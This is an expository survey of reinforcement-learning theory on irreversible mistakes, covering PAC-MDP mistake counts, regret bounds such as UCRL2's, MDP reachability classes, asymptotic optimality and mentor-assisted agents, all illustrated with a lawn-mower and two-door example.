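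This passage is evidence that theorists of the period were aware of irreversible mistakes. By 2002, something close to the two-door example had appeared in one of the field's main papers. Brafman and Tennenholtz used it to explain why nobody should demand more of a learner, but did not ask how a learner might avoid such choices or get help with them.

### Counting poor steps

The next definition judges the learner throughout its run. In a doctoral thesis, Kakade (2003), *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, argued that mixing times were irrelevant to how E3 behaves, and proposed counting the steps on which a learner acts poorly. A step t counts as poor if

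V^A(sₜ) < V*(sₜ) − ε

Here sₜ is the learner's current state, V* is the optimal value of that state, and V^A is the learning algorithm's expected return from that point on, given its history so far. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of poor steps over the whole run.

Kakade proved that a modified R-MAX keeps the number of mistakes below a fixed bound with high probability, however long it runs. The theorem doesn't require a particular mixing time or states that are reachable from one another. Its main limitation, Kakade noted, is that it covers only the states the learner "happens to visit", so the learner need not find a good policy for every state.

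Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, based the standard definition of PAC-MDP on the number of poor steps an algorithm takes. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every ε and δ, this number has probability at least 1 − δ of staying below a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). They compared the definition with Nick Littlestone's 1988 mistake-bound model, which limits the number of wrong predictions a program makes over its whole run.

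They acknowledged that the PAC-MDP definition places no "limitations on when the algorithm acts poorly or how poorly it acts". Valiant's learner, by contrast, makes all its mistakes before it delivers its rule.

Strehl and Littman had already explained why the bound can't specify when the mistakes will happen. A learner may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment, and it will make mistakes once it gets there. For example, a mower that finds a gap in the hedge after ten years on the same lawn has to learn the ground on the other side. A late discovery may make some mistakes unavoidable, but it doesn't explain why the bound should count a step that falls short by slightly more than ε the same as one that falls short by the largest possible amount.

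### The two-door score

In the two-door example with γ = 0.9, the optimal value at the start is 9. A learner that walks through the bad door has an expected return of 0, which falls short by 9 and counts as one mistake. In the bad room, the optimal value and the learner's own value are both 0, so no later step is a mistake, and the total for an infinite run is one.

A learner that picks a door by tossing a fair coin has an expected return of 4.5 at the start. It makes one mistake, even if it goes through the good door, and none afterwards. No learner can make more than one mistake here, so every algorithm, including one that always goes left and never learns, satisfies the PAC-MDP bound on mistakes in these two environments.

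In the garden, a trap can even reduce the number of mistakes. A mower that slides into the pond on its first pass makes at most one mistake, because all policies are equally good once it is in the pond, while a mower that stays on the grass can keep making mistakes for thousands of steps.

The PAC-MDP theorems hold in every finite MDP, including those with traps, so they are an exception to Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 criticism that most exploration guarantees assumed every state is reachable from every other. The theorems compare the learner with the best policy from its current state, and this standard drops as soon as the learner enters a trap. The criticism that the early theorems set no limit on harmful events still fully applies.

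Strehl and Littman also proposed the average loss, a measure based on the rewards that a learner actually collects. For each step in a run of H steps, the discounted reward that the learner collects from then until the end of the run is subtracted from the optimal value of the current state. The average loss is the mean of these differences. They proved that, with high probability, a PAC-MDP algorithm also keeps the average loss small if the run is long enough.

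A learner behind the bad door has a loss of 9 on the first step and 0 on all the others, so its average loss over 1,000 steps is 0.009. A learner behind the good door has an average loss of about 0.09, ten times as much, because the losses on its last few dozen steps include rewards it would have collected after the run ended. The bad room has no rewards to miss. The gap between the averages shrinks as H grows, but only because both approach zero, so average loss doesn't distinguish the two learners in the long run either.

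### How many mistakes the bounds allow

Strehl and colleagues gave the best bounds then known for two algorithms. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, R-MAX takes at most

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

poor steps, and Delayed Q-learning at most

SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸)

Delayed Q-learning (2006) keeps a table of values, as ordinary Q-learning does, instead of a model. The values start too high. After trying an action a set number of times, the algorithm averages the results, adds a small bonus, and lowers the table entry if the new figure is clearly smaller. R-MAX estimates the probability of reaching each state from each state-action pair, S²A numbers in all. Delayed Q-learning needs only the SA entries in its table, so its bound on mistakes grows more slowly with the number of states.

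In a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10, so ε = 0.1 is one per cent of it. The R-MAX bound is then 4 × 10¹³ poor steps, which would take over a million years at one step per second. The Delayed Q-learning bound is ten times higher, and it falls below the R-MAX bound only when there are more than 1,000 states.

The number is so large partly because Strehl and colleagues' proof multiplies the number of times the learner can run into something unknown by about 1,000, since a poor policy may need many attempts to reach an action that the learner doesn't yet know. Without that factor, there are still 4 × 10¹⁰ encounters with the unknown, or 100 million tries for each of the 400 state-action pairs. If one of those pairs carried the mower's 10 per cent risk of sliding, 100 million tries would mean about ten million slides, provided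 that someone pulled the mower out each time.

These are worst-case bounds, and Strehl and colleagues warn that they can be too conservative for the MDPs people meet in practice. They list conditions that make the bounds smaller. For example, if each action can lead to only a few states, a factor of S drops out and the R-MAX figure falls to 4 × 10¹¹. Kearns and Singh called their bounds "far too large" to establish that E3 was practical, and expected a real implementation to do considerably better.

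This is a fair reply to a complaint about speed, but it doesn't address harm, because the bound only limits the number of poor steps and one poor step can be fatal. A learner guided by optimism is also likely to take a fatal step early.

Prior knowledge can change this. Strehl and colleagues allow R-MAX to start from any upper limit on an action's true value, in place of the largest conceivable return. With the original rewards, the bank's true value is 9.9, so the owner would need a limit between 9.9 and 10 to keep the mower away, and would almost have to know the bank's value beforehand. A rougher limit would be enough if the hazard were more serious. If a slide cost 50 points, the bank would be worth 4.9, and the owner could safely set the limit at 9. The mower would begin with the level ground, learn that it is worth 10, and never try the bank. Strehl and colleagues introduced these limits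 to obtain tighter bounds and did not present them as a safety measure, but they would protect this mower.

Theorists have since reduced the bounds a great deal. In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) cite improvements by Szita and Szepesvári in 2010 and Auer in 2011, and improve on these for MDPs in which each action leads to at most two possible states. Their proof uses an inequality that accounts for how much the outcomes vary. They also proved a lower bound of the same form, which is a number of poor steps that no algorithm can guarantee to stay under in every MDP. This bound is much higher than the one Strehl and colleagues had found.

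For the general case, Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, gave an algorithm whose bound matches that lower bound when ε is small enough. To their knowledge, it is the first to do so without a simulator that the learner can query about any state. The table gives each result for the same example, again without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Result | Poor steps | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning, in Strehl and colleagues | SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
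| R-MAX, in Strehl and colleagues | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Szita and Szepesvári, 2010 | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Auer, 2011 | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Ma and Lee | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A / (ε(1 − γ)²) | 8 × 10⁷ |
| Lattimore and Hutter, at most two next states | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Lower bound, Lattimore and Hutter | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Lower bound, Strehl and colleagues | SA / ε² | 4 × 10⁴ |

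Between 2009 and 2025 the figure for general MDPs fell from 4 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10⁷, which at one step per second is about two and a half years. The lower bound shows that little further improvement is possible in the worst case. The definition of a poor step has not changed, and Ma and Lee still use Kakade's comparison between the learner's value and the optimal value of its current state. Their algorithm also favors unfamiliar actions. It replaces part of an action's estimated reward with a bonus for uncertainty, and the part it replaces is larger for less familiar actions. A mower that had rarely tried the bank would go there mainly for that reason.

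Steier credits Zhang and colleagues with settling the best achievable rate for learning in episodes, which is the SAH³/ε² given earlier. Each new episode resets the learner, as Fiechter's reset button does, so a learner that goes through the bad door loses one episode and can choose again in the next.

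## Regret bounds and the assumption that mistakes can be undone

Regret depends on how much reward each step loses, whereas the PAC-MDP measure counts poor steps. Long before reinforcement learning existed, statisticians used the idea of regret under other names to choose between two treatments while still finding out which was better.

### Sacrifices to the worse treatment

Thompson (1933), in *Likelihood that One Unknown Probability exceeds Another*, started from the probability P that the first of two treatments is better, given the results so far. Suppose P is 0.8. An experimenter who drops the second treatment has a 20 per cent chance of losing the better one, so the expected "sacrifice to the inferior treatment" is 0.2 for every individual treated afterwards. Thompson proposed giving the first treatment to a share P of individuals and the second to the rest. The expected sacrifice is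 then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per individual, which is higher at first but falls as further results move P towards 0 or 1. Alternating between the treatments would give half of all individuals the inferior one for as long as it continued.

Thompson's rule therefore accepts more harm now in return for less harm later. In *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), Thompson tested the rule with ball bearings shaken in the lid of a cardboard box. In four simulated runs of 40 trials each, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. The rule chose the useless treatment 5, 9, 7 and 5 times, causing 26 failures. Thompson compared these with the 13 failures expected if the better treatment had been used instead. The difference, 13 extra failures in 160 trials, is the regret. Alternating between the treatments would have caused about 40 extra failures.

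*Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) studied the same problem with two biased coins and a dollar for each head. Robbins measured the average loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". Someone who picks a coin at random and sticks to it may lose up to 50 cents per toss. Keeping the same coin after heads and switching after tails cuts the worst case to about 17 cents. Robbins also gave a rule whose average loss approaches zero. The player tosses each coin at fixed times that become increasingly rare, and otherwise tosses the coin with the better record.

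The medical origin of regret is clearer in Thompson's work than in Robbins's. Robbins's 1952 paper mentions treatments only in a list of possible applications that also includes varieties of seed, though *A Sequential Test for Two Binomial Populations* (Robbins, 1974) mentions the choice between two medical treatments.

Theorists now call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. The learner repeatedly chooses among the same options, and each option has a fixed average reward. If the best average is μ*, the regret after T choices is

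Tμ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Every patient who receives the worse treatment adds to this total, but better choices for later patients can make up for early losses. The bandit model also assumes that the experimenter can recover from any mistake, because a bad choice doesn't change the options available later. A patient may die of the worse treatment, but the experimenter has the same two options for the next patient.

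### Regret in an MDP

In an MDP, a bad choice can put the learner in a worse position for its next choice. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner extended regret to this setting in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), and Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) published a longer journal version under the same title. They wanted to measure performance during learning, whereas much earlier work had judged the policy that came out at the end. They used undiscounted rewards between 0 and 1 and defined regret as

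Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where ρ* is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy achieves.

Jaksch and colleagues compare the learner with an optimal policy that follows its own path from the start. Unlike the standard in Strehl and Littman's average loss, their benchmark ρ* does not depend on where the learner has ended up, so a learner in a trap is still compared with a policy that never entered it.

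They also introduced the diameter D of an MDP. For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the shortest average time, and D is the largest of these shortest times.

To give the mower's garden a finite diameter, suppose the pond has a slippery ramp, which gives the mower a 1 in 20 chance of climbing out on each step. Getting out then takes 20 steps on average, and getting in by mowing the bank takes ten, so D is 20. A pass along the bank now earns 1.8 points and takes three steps on average, counting any time in the pond. Mowing the level ground would have earned 3 points in those three steps, so each pass adds 1.2 to the regret on average.

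### How UCRL2 works

The algorithm in both papers is UCRL2, which applies the same optimism as R-MAX but uses its data from the first try onward. It runs in episodes and does the following in each one.

1. It estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities of every state-action pair from all its experience so far.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of tries. All MDPs within these margins form the confidence set, which contains the true MDP with high probability.
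3. It searches this set for the MDP that offers the highest average reward, and computes a near-optimal policy for that optimistic model.
4. It follows the policy until it has tried some action in some state as often during this episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then a new episode begins.

The last rule makes policy changes rare, since each one requires the learner to double its experience of some state-action pair (or try a new one).

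Before the mower first enters the pond, its confidence set includes MDPs in which the pond gives the highest possible reward, so optimism may even lead it there. After it learns that the pond gives no reward, it can still be optimistic about the bank. The margin for transition probabilities at step t is √(14S log(2At/δ)/N), and it applies to the sum of the errors. A model in which the mower never slides off the bank is wrong by 0.1 for sliding and 0.1 for staying dry, or 0.2 in total. With δ = 0.1, the margin falls below 0.2 only after nearly 10,000 passes along the bank. Until then, UCRL2 mostly chooses the bank, and the mower slides into the pond about 1,000 times.

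### The bounds and the diameter

Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · DS√(AT log(T/δ))

in any MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D. The regret grows roughly as √T, so the regret per step shrinks towards zero. By their calculation, the earlier PAC bounds for E3 and R-MAX imply regret of order T^(2/3) at best.

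Auer and colleagues explain the factor D by noting that exploring may take the learner into a "bad part" of the MDP, and that it may need about D steps to get back to a good part. One exploratory action can therefore lose the learner up to about D points.

The proof uses the same fact. The optimistic model predicts an average reward of at least about ρ*, so the regret is at most about the amount by which the model overestimates. Most of the overestimate comes from errors in the transition probabilities, which are of order √(S/N) for a state-action pair tried N times. These errors matter only to the extent that some states are better to be in than others. No state can be more than D points better than another, because a learner in the worse state could travel to the better one in D steps and miss at most one point per step. Summing √(S/N) over all tries of the SA state-action pairs gives at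 most about S√(AT), and multiplying by D gives the bound.

For D = 20, S = 100, A = 4 and T = 10¹⁰, the bound without constants and logarithms is 20 × 100 × √(4 × 10¹⁰) = 4 × 10⁸, or 0.04 per step. The full formula with δ = 0.1 gives about 7 × 10¹⁰. A learner can lose at most one point per step, or T in total, so a bound this large rules nothing out. The theorem guarantees regret of 0.04 per step only after about 8 × 10¹⁴ steps, or some 26 million years at one step per second.

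They also proved a lower bound. For any algorithm there is an MDP in which its expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT), provided that there are at least ten states and ten actions and that D and T are large enough. No algorithm can therefore remove the dependence on D altogether. The proof uses an MDP in which one action is slightly better than many similar ones and moving between good and bad states is slow. For D = 40, S = 100, A = 10 and T = 10¹⁰, the lower bound is 300,000, while the upper bound is about 1.3 × 10⁹ without its constants and logarithms. Both bounds grow as √T, but the upper bound is larger by a factor of about √(DS), again ignoring constants and logarithms.

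If the ramp is more slippery and the mower needs 100 steps to climb out, the diameter is 100 and the bound is five times as large as before. In the case with 100 states, four actions and 10¹⁰ steps, the bound reaches T when D is 500, even without constants. If the ramp disappears, D is infinite and the theorem no longer limits regret. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledged that a finite diameter "seems necessary for interesting bounds".

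### The two doors under regret

In the two-door example, the best policy averages one point per step in the long run, so ρ* is 1. A learner that goes through the good door misses only the first step's reward, so its regret is 1 however long it runs. A learner that goes through the bad door has regret T after T steps, so its average regret stays at one point per step.

Unlike the PAC-MDP count and average loss, regret separates the two learners by as much as bounded rewards allow.

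For the same reason, no algorithm can have a good regret bound here. Wang and Si (2026) analyse the same pair of environments in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*. They prove that every learner has a long-run expected regret of at least 1/2 per step in at least one of them. Choosing the first action by coin toss gives exactly 1/2 in both. They explain that the learner visits the first state only once, so it cannot learn which action is right there.

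Measuring regret therefore revealed irreversible mistakes, and theorists who used it had to exclude environments where such mistakes can happen. Moldovan and Abbeel's criticism of the communicating assumption applies exactly to UCRL2.

### Communicating, weakly communicating and ergodic MDPs

The literature uses several versions of this assumption, and its terms conflict.

A finite MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite. It is weakly communicating if its states divide into two groups, one in which any state can be reached from any other under some policy, and another, possibly empty, whose states are transient under every policy. The learner eventually leaves transient states for good or never visits them.

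An MDP is ergodic, in Jaksch and colleagues' sense, if every policy eventually reaches every state. This is a much stronger condition than being communicating, which requires only that some policy reaches every state. Boone (2025) uses "ergodic" in the same way in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*.

Four versions of the garden show the differences.

| Way out of the pond | Level ground | Class |
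|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Occasionally slides into the pond | Ergodic |
| Ramp | Always safe | Communicating, not ergodic |
| None | Occasionally slides into the pond | Weakly communicating, not communicating |
| None | Always safe | None of these |

The last row is the original garden, and the two-door example belongs there too. Theorists often call this general case multichain.

The safety literature's looser use of "ergodic" to mean communicating can mislead, because environments that are ergodic in the strict sense can make a safety guarantee impossible. The first garden is ergodic in this sense, so no policy can keep the mower out of the pond forever or keep it in the pond forever. No policy there can guarantee that the mower never slides, but in the second garden a policy can easily do so by staying on the level ground.

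Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2023) use the term in a third way in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*. They call an MDP "uniformly ergodic" if each policy settles into a single steady state regardless of where it starts. The third garden meets this definition because every policy ends up in the pond and stays there.

That garden also shows that weakly communicating MDPs can contain traps, as long as no policy can avoid them forever. Suppose a mower on level ground slides one time in a thousand. A mower that stays on level ground earns about 1,000 points before it slides, and one that mows the bank earns about 18. Both average zero in the long run, so ρ* is 0 and neither can have positive regret. Every upper bound on regret therefore holds for both, although the mower on level ground works for about a hundred times as long.

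### States that the learner can't reach

Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that ordinary problems are often not communicating for the harmless reason that their designers list states that can never occur. In the video game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a wall whose only gap is in the middle can be drawn on the screen, but the player can't produce it from a full wall. In a standard taxi problem, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable.

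UCRL algorithms handle unreachable states badly because they assume that any state they have never visited gives the highest reward, and keep trying to reach it. In the taxi experiment by Fruit and colleagues, UCRL's regret grew in proportion to T, the total number of steps. Their algorithm, TUCRL, stops considering a transition to an unvisited state once it has tried the action more than about √(t/SA) times without seeing that transition, where t is the number of steps so far, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 states and four actions, that is 5,000 tries after 10¹⁰ steps. TUCRL's regret grows as √T and depends only on the diameter of the reachable part of the state space.

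The paper's abstract says that TUCRL works in any finite MDP, but the theorem applies only if the learner can get back to the start from every state it can reach. Neither the original garden nor the two-door example meets this condition. TUCRL does handle states that the learner can't reach.

Fruit and colleagues also proved that, without prior knowledge, an efficient learner must keep testing unlikely transitions indefinitely, which adds to its regret. Suppose there may be a gap in the hedge with better grass behind it, and the mower has never found one. If it stops looking too early, it may miss the better grass forever, but if there is no gap, it wastes time by continuing to look. In a communicating MDP, UCRL2 can eventually reduce the growth of its regret from √T to log T. They showed that no algorithm can do this when the gap doesn't exist and also find the gap reasonably fast whenever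 it does.

### Weaker assumptions since 2025

Recent regret bounds are sharper, and some rely on weaker assumptions. Boone gave an algorithm whose regret grows as log T with the best possible constant in every communicating MDP. Several earlier results of this kind required the strict form of ergodicity.

Other work replaces the diameter with a smaller number, the span of the optimal bias. The span is the largest difference in total reward between starting an optimal policy in one state and starting it in another. An empty, remote corner of the garden can make the diameter very large but hardly changes the span. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, gave an efficient algorithm that has regret of order √(HSAT), where H is the span, and does not need H as an input. The previous algorithm with these properties was guaranteed to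 reach that rate only after H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, and S⁴⁰ alone is 10⁸⁰ for 100 states.

The span helps when some states are hard to reach, but not when bad states are hard to leave. In the garden with the ramp, the mower loses 20 points by starting in the pond, and this loss grows without limit as the ramp gets worse. Zamir and colleagues still assume a weakly communicating MDP for their result. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* makes the same assumption in its November 2026 theorem on how much data a learner needs to find a near-optimal policy for average reward.

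Zamir and colleagues also bound a second measure, γ-regret, without this assumption. Each step adds (1 − γ)V*(sₜ) minus the reward, where V* is the optimal discounted value of the learner's current state. In the two-door example with γ = 0.9, the first step adds 0.1 × 9 − 0 = 0.9. Every later step adds 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 in the good room and 0 − 0 = 0 in the bad room, so the total is 0.9 whichever door the learner chooses. The assumption is unnecessary because γ-regret, like the PAC-MDP count, compares the learner's performance with what is achievable from its current state.

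Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor what to do. Their learner has no resets and may face irreversible choices. They measured its regret against the mentor, with both starting in the same state, so regret includes the full loss from entering a trap. They proved that both the regret per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help go to zero, even with infinitely many states. In the two-door example, one question at the start is enough, provided the mentor knows the right door. The theorem does not require mistakes to be reversible, because the mentor gives the learner information that UCRL2 does not have, but it does assume that what the learner is told in one state remains useful in similar states.

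### Equal regret, unequal harm

Suppose two mowers each run for a million steps in a garden where every mistake can be undone and the best policy earns one point per step. The first mows slightly too high and loses 0.01 points on every step. The second mows perfectly except once, when it cuts through a power cable and loses 10,000 points. Both have a regret of 10,000, but most owners would much prefer the first mower.

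Raising the penalty for cutting the cable increases the second mower's regret, but it doesn't make the theorem more protective. Jaksch and colleagues note that all their bounds scale with the range of the rewards. With a penalty of 10,000, the simplified bound of 4 × 10⁸ in the earlier example becomes about 4 × 10¹², which allows 4 × 10⁸ cut cables in 10¹⁰ steps, or one every 25 steps. With a penalty of 100,000, the bound is ten times higher and allows the same number of cut cables.

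A learner might do much better than its regret bound. Although the rate the bound allows falls as T grows, the total it allows still rises with √T. To limit cut cables separately, a theorem must bound a second total alongside regret. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026), for example, bounds constraint violations as well as regret.

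## What can be guaranteed without prior knowledge

The learner in the two-door example must choose before it has any information, so neither a safety guarantee nor a good regret bound is possible.

### The two-world argument

No learner can guarantee that it avoids the bad room with probability at least 0.9, whichever door leads there. Let p be the probability that a learner goes left. It has observed nothing when it chooses, so p is the same in both worlds. If the bad room is on the left, the learner enters it with probability p, and if it is on the right, with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, which exceeds the 0.1 that the guarantee would allow.

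Tossing a fair coin gives exactly 1/2 in both worlds, and no learner does better in the worst case. More computing power doesn't help, because the learner has no data to compute with.

The odds get worse if the choice repeats. Suppose the good room contains another pair of doors, and so on for ten rounds, and no round gives a clue about the right door in the next. There are then 1,024 possible worlds. Any learner's chance of getting through, averaged over all of them, is 1 in 1,024, so in at least one world its chance is no better than that.

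### Dropping the premises

The argument assumes that the learner has no warning signs, no one to help it, and no information about which world is more likely. Dropping any of these assumptions can help, but someone then has to supply knowledge that the learner didn't have.

Suppose a warning sign, an arrow above the doors, points to the good room nine times in ten. A learner that follows the arrow enters the bad room with probability 0.1 in both worlds, but it must know beforehand that the arrow is usually right. If the arrow might equally well be wrong nine times in ten, there are four possible worlds. The arrow is then as likely to point left when it is reliable and the good room is on the left as when it is unreliable and the good room is on the right. The learner again cannot guarantee a probability of entering the bad room below 1/2.

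Plaut and colleagues mention a more natural kind of warning that their model leaves out. Someone who gets serious but nonfatal food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. The warning works because small harms from food resemble large ones. The mower gets no such warning because it either stays dry or ends up in the pond.

A prior assigns a probability to each possible world before learning starts. If the prior gives the left door a 0.9 chance of being the good one, the learner goes left. If the prior is accurate, the learner's overall risk is 0.1, but it still fails every time in the world where the good room is on the right. The guarantee covers an average over worlds and is only as good as the prior. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that a bad enough prior can make a Bayesian learner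 stick to an arbitrarily bad policy, as long as that policy earns some reward. For example, a mower that was nearly certain of finding water beyond one corner of the lawn would mow that corner forever and never learn that it was wrong.

Help is the most effective of the three. As with regret, one question to someone who knows the doors is enough.

Plaut and colleagues sort the known ways around the problem into three groups: assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the learner knowledge in advance, and letting it ask for help. Methods in the second group may tell the learner exactly which actions are catastrophic or start it with a policy known to be safe.

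### Asymptotic optimality

If nobody can promise safety in every world, a theorist might settle for a promise that the learner will eventually perform well. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this promise. Let h be everything the agent has seen and done up to step t, and scale values so that the largest possible reward forever is worth 1. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

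V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as t → ∞

where V*(h) is the best value that any policy could achieve from that point on. If outcomes are random, this must happen with probability 1. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only needs the average of this gap over time to go to zero, so it may keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

As in the PAC-MDP definition, both values cover only reward from the current step onwards, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged that an agent could enter an inescapable "hell" and still satisfy their definition. They thought this was unavoidable for learning algorithms, including PAC algorithms, in environments with traps.

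Their class of environments is much larger than the class of finite MDPs. It consists of every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate, including ones whose rules change over time or depend on the whole past. Later work added random environments.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if its discounting is computable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proved that an agent called Inq, which explores at random, is strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap goes to zero for an agent based on Thompson's 1933 rule. This agent picks a world at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that world for a while, and then picks again.

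Leike and colleagues could bound this agent's regret only by assuming that the environment allows recovery from mistakes. Without that assumption, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, even the optimal discounted policy's regret may grow in proportion to time. In the garden, for example, the optimal policy with γ = 0.8 is to mow the bank on every pass. Once the mower slides into the pond, it loses one point per step forever compared with a mower on the level ground.

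### Trying everything

Asymptotic optimality is therefore a weak guarantee, but achieving it is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then for any given event, it will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. An agent has access to an event if it keeps reaching recognisable situations in which some fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

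Cohen, Catt and Hutter apply this to the event "the agent gets destroyed". An agent that keeps having opportunities to destroy itself will eventually take one. They call an agent that runs out of such opportunities incapacitated, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

The theorem requires the true environment to satisfy the No Heaven Assumption, which says that no course of action leads to a value approaching 1, meaning near-maximal reward forever. The garden satisfies it because, with γ = 0.9, the best policy achieves a return of 10 out of a conceivable 20, or 0.5 on the scaled measure. The two-door example violates it because the good room gives the largest reward forever.

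To follow the proof in the garden example, suppose the mower makes 50 passes along the bank, stays dry, and never goes there again. Suppose a second garden behaves exactly like the first until the 51st pass, after which every reward is 2 forever. A program can simulate this garden by adding a counter, so it belongs to the class of computable environments. The mower never makes the 51st pass, so it sees and does the same things in both gardens. But in the second garden it is always one pass away from permanent maximal reward, so the optimal value is at least 0.9 while the mower's stays at 0.5. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee of optimality in every computable environment.

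The mower must therefore make the 51st pass and, by the same argument, every later pass for as long as it stays on the grass. Its chance of staying dry for n passes is 0.9ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Cohen, Catt and Hutter use induction to extend the argument from single actions to plans of any length. They also prove a version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which have to try everything only in situations that make up a lasting share of their experience.

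### What the theorem implies for recoverability

Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude that the theorem partly justifies assuming that every mistake is recoverable, because it shows how poor a learner's prospects are without that assumption. They also conclude that it casts doubt on whether theorems that rely on the assumption apply to the real world. They compare it with the assumption that noise follows a normal distribution. An algorithm designed for normal noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but an algorithm designed for recoverable mistakes may fail completely if it makes an unrecoverable one. A bound that assumes recoverable mistakes therefore gives no assurance in an environment where some mistakes are permanent, even if no better bound exists.

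They also point out that people already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps. Their result is more troubling because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret.

However, the theorem gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. The mower whose exploration faded was also certain to slide eventually, but if it ranked its actions correctly, it had about a 70 per cent chance of staying dry for a million steps. An owner who plans to replace the mower in ten years can ignore what would happen if it ran forever.

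"Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. If the owner fences the pond, the mower can no longer slide in, so it counts as incapacitated and satisfies the theorem even though it still cuts grass. Cohen, Catt and Hutter concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself.

The most important objection is to the class of environments. The proof relies on worlds in which a mower's 51st pass along a slippery bank leads to paradise, a possibility no owner would worry about missing. Lattimore and Hutter chose the computable environments on the philosophical grounds that the class is sure to contain the real world if the laws of physics are computable. But they also considered that even weak asymptotic optimality might be too strong a requirement, and suggested smaller classes such as finite MDPs.

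Even if the class of environments is narrowed to finite MDPs, a mower guaranteed to become optimal with probability 1 in all of them must keep making passes along the bank forever. In one such MDP, each pass has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to permanent maximal reward, and a mower that gives up after 50 passes will probably never find out. The mower can stop only if its designer accepts some probability of failure or knows a limit on what the bank could be worth, like the limit of 9 that would have kept R-MAX on the level ground.

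A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring and so fail to be asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent's prior probability that the date never comes is 1/2. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But after a failed try at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the date will ever come below 1 per cent, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying the second action and would not discover a change at step 200.

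They regard this as reasonable behaviour. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tested it. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, which an asymptotically optimal agent would have to do.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. On each step it either takes the action with the highest expected return under its current beliefs or defers to a mentor, such as a human or an existing safe program. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's next actions, about the environment or about how the mentor behaves.

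With probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring to its mentor goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee may do better. The proof assumes that Mentee's prior covers the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that its discounting doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Because its prior uncertainty is finite, Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information, so its reasons to defer eventually run out, though there is no fixed limit on how many times it defers.

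Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that Mentee may still destroy itself when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. This can happen in the two-door example because their formula keeps Mentee's chance of deferring on the first step below 0.8. If it doesn't defer, it picks a door by itself, so in at least one of the two worlds it has at least a 1 in 10 chance of entering the bad room. The theorem still holds there, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, and a mentor in the bad room would also earn nothing.

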